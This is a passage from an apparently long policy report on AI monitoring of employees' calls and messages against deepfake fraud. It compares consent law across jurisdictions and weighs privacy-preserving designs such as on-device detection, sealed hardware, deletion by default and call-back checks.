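5. Sign contracts that stop the vendor from using the audio for itself, and make sure that any transfer of the Munich data to the United States meets the GDPR's conditions.
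6. Give the New York clerk written notice and get an acknowledgment.
7. Announce the agent when the call begins, and get everyone's agreement before it receives any sound.

Under New York law, as under federal law, the clerk's consent alone would normally be enough. The last step is mainly for Munich and Chicago. German criminal law punishes unauthorised recording of private speech with up to three years in prison and also restricts listening devices. Illinois bans secretly recording or listening to a private conversation without everyone's consent. It is less clear how either law applies to software that analyses sound and immediately discards it, so asking is safer.

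Illinois would also require a written release from the client if the agent stored a voiceprint to tell the speakers apart. The firm could avoid this by checking only whether the client's voice is synthetic, which doesn't require identifying anyone. Even then, a court might have to decide whether the measurements amounted to a voiceprint. If the client refuses, the firm should leave the agent out and have the clerk ring the director on a known number.

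The voice check itself would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, because confirming that one person is who they claim to be falls outside the rules on remote identification. Those rules might apply if the agent compared every voice with samples from all 10,000 staff to find out who was speaking. According to the Commission's draft, telling people about such a system isn't enough to make them active participants.

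### Does consent mean anything at work?

The director in Munich can sign a consent form but may reasonably wonder about the consequences of refusing. European data-protection authorities consider consent unsuitable for most uses of data at work, because employees depend on their employer and can't refuse freely. The British regulator takes much the same view. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. The company had not offered them a clear alternative.

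Illinois, by contrast, lets a firm make enrolment part of the job. Its biometric law defines a written release to include one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". Some American judges have been more sceptical of employee consent. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's supreme court protected an employee's emails to her lawyer on a company laptop. Adem and colleagues note that the court refused to treat an unclear monitoring policy as meaningful consent and stressed the unequal bargaining power between employers and employees.

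The best defence of consent is that it can be real when refusing has few consequences. German law accepts that an employee may consent freely to something that brings a benefit or serves a shared interest. A director who is tired of criminals imitating her might well want the voice check. Her consent would be credible if she could use a call-back instead and nobody treated her worse for it.

Where the law rejects employees' consent as a basis for monitoring, the employer argues instead that the monitoring is necessary, and a regulator may disagree years later. Employees still have no veto, but this test protects them better than a consent form they can't refuse to sign, provided somebody enforces it. Works councils can intervene earlier because they can bargain before the system starts and their members are legally protected against dismissal.

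Employers reply that they often have no choice either. Banks must keep records of business messages, and EU investment firms must record calls about client orders. The GDPR also requires every company to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and a regulator may punish an employer that ignored an obvious threat. Employers argue that if each employee could opt out of monitoring, a dishonest one could do so to avoid detection.

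The argument that the law requires monitoring is convincing for a trading desk, where the law specifies what to record. It is much weaker for a retailer that wants to read every message, because a general duty to keep data secure doesn't prescribe a method, and most measures that security specialists recommend don't involve reading conversations. Where a specific duty does apply, the employer should name it and tell staff they can't refuse, since asking for consent would suggest a choice they don't have.

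## Designs that keep the security benefit and collect less

A firm that has to show why its monitor is necessary will find this easier if the monitor collects little data. Firms can use technical designs to limit which data exists and organisational rules to limit what people may do with it. Each design below reduces some of the harms of monitoring but not others, so most firms would need several.

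### Checking on the employee's own device

Fraunhofer's prototype detector analyses a call's video and audio together on a participant's own laptop, so it doesn't have to send either to a server. It needs a modern graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

Running the detector on each laptop removes the central copy. An intruder would have to break into laptops one at a time, and no vendor or model provider receives the call. This doesn't make the detector more accurate. Local software can also still save files, so the firm has to make it discard the sound and the scores. The detector analyses the other people on the call too, and Fraunhofer describes whether they must consent as an open legal question.

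The system is still a proof of concept, and many office laptops lack such a graphics card. Fraunhofer suggests that a company could instead analyse its most important meetings on its own secure server. This would bring back a central point of access, but to far fewer calls.

Written messages can also stay on the device. The language model that Gosmar and Dahl ran on a laptop took 9.47 seconds per message, so checking 200 incoming messages a day would take about half an hour of computing. But each laptop would process only its own user's messages, so none could be used to connect the questions that the false auditor put to three different clerks.

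### Proof of identity when a call begins

A firm can check who is on a call by asking for proof of identity at the start, most simply a company login, instead of listening throughout. Okta (2023), which runs sign-in systems for employers, announced a feature with Zoom that uses this login to verify participants' identities in end-to-end encrypted meetings. Beyond Identity's *RealityCheck* shows whether each participant in a Teams meeting or chat has authenticated. Neither check depends on what people say. The fake colleagues on the Arup call would probably have failed either check, but the employee would still have had to notice that the proof was missing.

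Other products check the participant's face. In April 2026 Zoom (2026) announced an integration with World ID, Tools for Humanity's identity system. When someone joins a call, an app compares a frame of their video with their enrolment image and a fresh selfie. If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears beside their name. A host can require the check before letting people in, and participants can request another during the call, which helps if an impostor takes over halfway through. Zoom says the matching happens on the user's device and that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive personal data.

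The badge shows that the face on the screen belongs to a real, enrolled person. This helps a clerk who knows what the finance director looks like, but it helps much less when a stranger claims to be the new auditor. Enrolment also has a privacy drawback, because it requires an iris scan by a device called the Orb, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings*. The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World* (2026) reports that regulators in Spain, Germany, the Philippines and elsewhere have taken action over the Orb.

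A third method is to ask the caller to do something that is difficult to fake with a face-swapping program. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this in 108 live sessions with six volunteers and two public face-swap tools. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. A detector that had not been trained on either tool's output had an AUC of 87.8 while people sat still and 98.8 across the actions.

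Smiling and other facial expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face lowered the AUC against one tool from 91.0 to 84.0, possibly because that tool has a setting for handling hands in front of the face. A firm would therefore have to keep testing its list of actions against new software.

The complete system let through 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. At that rate, the example firm would turn away five or six honest callers a day if it used the system on 50 daily calls. The test had only six volunteers, so the real rate could be much higher or lower. The actions could also be hard for some disabled staff, so the firm would need an alternative for them.

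A short check can also be secret. TechIntelPro's *iProov Announces Verified Meetings to Tackle Video Deepfakes* (2026) describes a product that runs when the host triggers it and reports red, amber or green, "with the participant unaware they are being checked". It looks for signs of a deepfake and tests whether the video comes from a physical camera. The camera test is valuable because Firc and colleagues fed all their fakes into the call through a virtual camera. But openness is one of the few features of monitoring that seem to improve workers' attitudes to it, and a secret check may be unlawful in places that require notice or consent.

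### Checks that only a risky request triggers

*Sensorial zero trust* is the idea that staff should no longer treat a familiar face or voice as proof of anything. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends running deepfake detectors at key checkpoints, such as when someone gives a spoken instruction for a transaction, but never relying on them alone. If the example firm were equally selective about the messages it stored, and kept only its 400 daily requests to pay a new account or change bank details, its seven-year store would hold 700,000 messages instead of 700 million.

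The privacy benefit depends on what starts the check. If software has to read every message to find the 400 requests, the firm still has a content monitor, though the monitor can delete most of what it reads. No software has to read the messages if the payment system starts the check when a clerk enters an unfamiliar account number.

That second version can fail on calls, because the clerk may enter the account number after the call has ended, when there is no face or voice left to test. The payment system could then require the supposed director to pass an identity check before it releases the money. Alternatively, the clerk could press a button to start the detector as soon as someone on a call mentions a payment. This collects less than listening from the beginning, but it depends on the clerk remembering to do it under pressure.

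### What AI features do to end-to-end encryption

*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that under end-to-end encryption, nobody except the sender and the intended recipients should be able to learn anything about a message's content, even its first letter or whether it contains a certain word. A risk score reveals something about the content, so a monitor on an employee's laptop breaks this guarantee if it sends the score to the compliance department, even if it doesn't send the message itself.

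That analysis concerns AI assistants, but its steps also apply to monitors. A model that runs wholly on the sender's or recipient's device is compatible with the encryption as long as its results stay there. Running the model on a server that reads unencrypted text is incompatible. If the server processes messages in some protected form, compatibility depends on the protection.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, so it would give the same kind of guarantee as the original encryption. But Knodel and colleagues cite a company's estimate that running an average-sized language model this way cost about $5,000 per word, which would put a 50-token verdict on one message at nearly $190,000. They consider the other option, sealed hardware, a real improvement over processing readable text, but with a different and weaker guarantee than encryption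 provides.

A model trained on many people's encrypted messages could also reveal those messages to anyone who uses it, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Knodel and colleagues conclude that no current privacy technique makes such training compatible with end-to-end encryption. They also recommend that AI features in encrypted apps stay off until users turn them on, and that software use a person's messages only to fulfil that person's requests. The second recommendation would allow a clerk to ask a laptop to check a suspicious call, but would rule out a monitor that the employer imposes on the clerk.

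In some products, turning on end-to-end encryption disables the built-in AI tools. In Teams meetings, it disables Copilot, live captions, transcription and recording, according to Microsoft's *Require end-to-end encryption for sensitive Teams meetings*. The encryption protects sound, video and shared screens but not the meeting's chat, which a content monitor could still read. Microsoft's *Use end-to-end encryption for Teams meetings* gives a limit of 200 participants for these meetings. A team could use this setting to keep the built-in AI tools out of a discussion about a sensitive complaint, provided that nobody discussed it in the chat.

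### Processing in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, is part of a processor that hides data from the rest of the machine and from whoever runs it. WhatsApp uses it to summarise encrypted messages on Meta's servers, as Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes. The user's phone first asks the server for an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software the server is running. The phone checks this fingerprint against a public log that another company, Cloudflare, maintains, and sends the messages, encrypted, only if the two match. A second outside company relays the traffic so that Meta doesn't learn the user's internet address, and the system can't access the messages after the session ends.

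Performance is no longer much of an obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a small language model and close to zero for a large one.

The security depends heavily on details. Two teams of auditors found 49 weaknesses in WhatsApp's system, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 of them. In one, the server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, and the phone would still have accepted the fingerprint as valid. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28, including that one, and partly fixed four. The other eight were minor.

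Researchers have extracted secret keys from current sealed processors by attaching a device between the processor and memory, according to SecurityWeek. Whoever houses the servers therefore still has to guard them against physical access.

For an employer, the main benefit is that neither the monitoring vendor nor the model provider could read staff messages, and a break-in like the one at TeleMessage would be much harder. But the flags have to leave the sealed part to be useful, and the employer still decides what the model looks for. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cautions that sealing a model does not by itself protect an agent's memory or the other tools it uses, so a monitor that remembers six weeks of conversation or emails its own alerts would need further protection.

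The public log for WhatsApp's system holds fingerprints of the language model's prompts as well as of the software, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). An employer could help limit function creep by publishing its monitor's prompt fingerprints in the same way. If an administrator added "complaints about pay" to the instructions, the fingerprint would change, and worker representatives could demand to see the new text. They would need to have seen the old text too in order to identify the change, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal what a prompt contains.

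### Deletion by default

Suppose the example firm's monitor discarded every message it didn't flag and kept the flagged ones for three months. With about 2,000 flags a day, its store would hold roughly 126,000 messages. (The chat service might still keep the originals, so the firm would have to shorten that period as well.)

Vendors can also change what their products keep by default. Microsoft planned to stop automatically saving a transcript when somebody used Copilot in a Teams meeting, starting in November 2025, according to Telkom University's *Copilot Transcription Behavior Changing for Teams Meetings*. The change removes a record that many participants may not have known existed, but Purview can still separately keep the questions people ask Copilot and its answers.

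A firm could protect employees who may need old messages as evidence by letting anyone place a hold on messages they sent or received, and by giving flagged employees a copy of the flag. Holds would have to be available without a manager's approval, or the people who most needed them might not ask.

### Who may open a record

If a firm has to store messages, it can encrypt them and split the key between the security team and either a department with a different boss or the works council, so that no one person can open the store. This prevents an executive from quietly searching a rival's messages, but it doesn't prevent both keyholders from agreeing to do so. It also doesn't restrict the scores and flags that the monitor sends out before anyone opens the store.

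Finland has required something similar for two decades. Its *Act on the Protection of Privacy in Working Life* (2004, English translation by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment) lets an employer open an absent employee's work email only in narrow circumstances, such as when it urgently needs a message to finish a negotiation and can't get the employee's consent in time. The system administrator must help, and another person must be present. Everyone involved signs a report of which message they opened, why, when and who learned its contents. The employee normally receives it without undue delay.

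Employers follow the procedure. Karelia (2013), a Finnish university of applied sciences, has a standard form for it, with a space to record who took part. The report is a better safeguard than an ordinary audit log because it goes to the person with the most reason to object. However, the two witnesses who can supervise the opening of one message could not supervise a language model that reads 400,000 messages a day. The closest equivalent would be to require two witnesses whenever a person opens a flagged message or searches the archive.

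The strictness also makes investigations harder. Waaralinna, Paloheimo and colleagues (2026), in *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, write that many personnel investigations would involve reading emails, which Finnish employers generally may not do on their own initiative. They add that the people involved are usually more than willing to hand over messages that support their side. That works for a dispute between colleagues, but an employee who has stolen something is unlikely to hand over the evidence.

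#### Finland's metadata rule

A separate Finnish law, nicknamed "Lex Nokia" after the phone maker, deals with leaks of trade secrets. Eurofound reported press rumours that Nokia had threatened to leave the country unless parliament passed it. The law lets employers examine message metadata, including size, but not content. Bird & Bird's *Finland* lists the conditions. An employer must name the people authorised to handle its trade secrets and may monitor only them. It must also write down its procedures, consult employee representatives, report on the monitoring every year, and notify the data-protection ombudsman before it starts monitoring.

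If 300 people at the example firm handled trade secrets, the monitor would process the metadata of 12,000 messages a day instead of the content of 400,000. It could detect a very large file going to a private address, but not a secret explained in a short email.

Until recently almost no employer had notified the ombudsman, though Bird & Bird reports a significant increase. Dittmar & Indrenius' *Adopting Lex Nokia rights for Enhancing Data Security* describes helping a major listed company through the process, and says the rights are available only to organisations with highly developed security practices. Employers may have been slow to use the rights because the conditions were too burdensome, because they didn't know the rule applied to them, or because they saw little need for such monitoring. No public figures show how many leaks the monitoring has caught, so the Finnish experience is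 evidence that firms can work under these limits but gives little indication of how much security they lose.

#### Outside custodians and worker inspection

An outside custodian would hold the records, or part of the key to decrypt them, and release what it holds only under agreed conditions. Cloudflare has a limited form of this role for WhatsApp, keeping the log of approved software but not the messages. Holding a key is safer than holding readable messages, which would make the custodian a new target for hackers, as TeleMessage was.

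Worker representatives can inspect searches only if they have a right to the information. A Bavarian rule for public employees, published by Gesetze Bayern, lets the main staff councils see information about how authorities log, analyse and check email and internet use, as far as they need it for their work. Representatives should see who searched, when and for what reason, but not the messages, because showing them the messages would expose staff.

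Firms can also publish the categories the monitor flags, such as payment fraud and theft of source code. Staff then know what to expect, without impostors learning which phrases to avoid. The list is more credible if the monitor has an expiry date, because monitoring then stops unless somebody makes the case for renewing it.

### A ban on discipline, as airlines have tried it

Airlines have long promised not to punish people for what safety systems record about them. In the United States, Aviation Safety Action Programs let pilots report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. A related programme, Flight Operations Quality Assurance, is closer to an AI monitor because it collects digital data from aircraft in service. An order by the FAA (2003), the US aviation regulator, protects this data and the pilots' identities from disclosure when an airline volunteers the data.

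The reporting programmes have been fragile. By early 2009, labour disputes had interrupted pilots' participation at four airlines, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). Delta's programme stopped in 2006 and did not resume for more than two years. The programmes at American, Comair and US Airways had to be renewed every two years, and they lapsed in late 2008. American's had run for 14 years and served as a model for others. NBC DFW reported that American's pilots' union accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes, and wanted stronger job protection in writing.

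In these disputes, an expiry date gave pilots a chance to refuse to continue on bad terms, but when talks failed, everyone lost the reports. Support for monitoring under such protections has nevertheless lasted. In March 2026, ALPA (2026), a union of more than 80,000 pilots, wrote in favour of the regulator continuing to collect the information it uses to oversee the flight-data programme.

An employer can't copy the promise completely, because it has to be able to dismiss an employee it catches stealing. It could ban the use of monitoring data for performance reviews, redundancy decisions and minor rule-breaking, and allow it only for a short list of serious offences. Employees who make honest mistakes, such as paying a false invoice, need the firmest protection.

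### One payment call under four arrangements

Suppose someone posing as the finance director asks a clerk on a video call to move money to a new account. In the third arrangement below, the payment system won't release the money until the real director has signed in with a company account and passed a short face check.

| Arrangement | What fraud it stops | What data remains | Who could misuse it |
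|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous cloud recording | Fakes that the detector recognises, if someone acts before the payment | Recordings, transcripts and scores of every call | Administrators, executives, the vendor and intruders |
| On-device checking | Fakes that the detector recognises, if the clerk heeds the warning | None, if the software discards everything | Whoever controls the software's updates |
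| Check triggered by the payment | Most impersonation behind a payment to a new account | A record of each check, and the enrolled faces | Payment administrators, and whoever holds the face data |
| Call-back with two approvals | Nearly all impersonation, if both people check independently | The payment record, two names and the time of the call | The two approvers, if they collude |

Continuous recording collects by far the most data and doesn't stop the fraud any better than the same detector running on a laptop. Its advantage is that investigators can watch the call afterwards. A firm that wants that evidence could let the clerk save a recording after a warning, with the participants' consent where the law requires it.

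Call-back also works against email fraud and against fakes that no detector recognises. The payment system should block a payment until a second employee has confirmed the call, so that people can't skip this step. This should apply even to the finance chief, because senior staff can be deceived too. Fraunhofer mentions a 2025 case in Singapore in which a chief financial officer was deceived on a Zoom call where his boss and everyone else were fake. He transferred roughly $500,000, which the authorities recovered.

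Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector recognises 80% of fakes and clerks act on three-quarters of its warnings, so that it stops 60% of fraudulent calls. If staff carry out the call-back properly 95% of the time, the call-back alone misses 5 frauds in 100, and the two together miss 2. That reduction is worth having if one loss could reach the size of Arup's, and an on-device detector provides it without a central store. The gain would be smaller if clerks who skip the call-back also tend to ignore warnings, which seems likely.

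### How these designs can fail

The employer usually controls the laptop, so it can change what monitoring software on it looks for. Critics of client-side scanning raised a similar concern about phones. Moving a language model onto the laptop doesn't make its prompt harder to change. Published fingerprints of the software and prompt would reveal a change only if someone outside management checked what each laptop was running.

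An employer can also revoke its promises, and even legal limits can accumulate exceptions. In Finland, employers may use workplace camera recordings only for the purpose of the surveillance and must destroy them within a year. But the same section of the law lets them use recordings to justify a dismissal or investigate harassment, and keep them longer for those reasons. Each exception is defensible, but together they cover much of what an employee might fear.

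Deleting messages protects staff against later policy changes better than a promise to limit how the messages are used. If the example firm's management changed its policy tomorrow, it could start collecting more, but it couldn't search messages it had already deleted. If the firm instead kept seven years of chat and banned its use for redundancies, the ban would protect staff only until someone lifted it.

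Collecting less weakens security most when an insider leaks information gradually. Neither a payment check nor a call-back would catch an engineer who describes a training method to an impostor over several weeks. Stricter identity checks on new outside contacts could expose the impostor, but they would not catch an engineer who had chosen to help a real competitor.

A retailer can probably accept this gap. An AI developer or a defence contractor may not be able to, but it can still limit whom it monitors. If 50 people had access to the model weights, a monitor that read only their messages would process 2,000 a day, or 0.5% of the example firm's traffic. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly flag about ten messages a day, few enough for a reviewer to read each in context. Those 50 people would give up much more privacy than their colleagues, so they should know this before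 they accept access.
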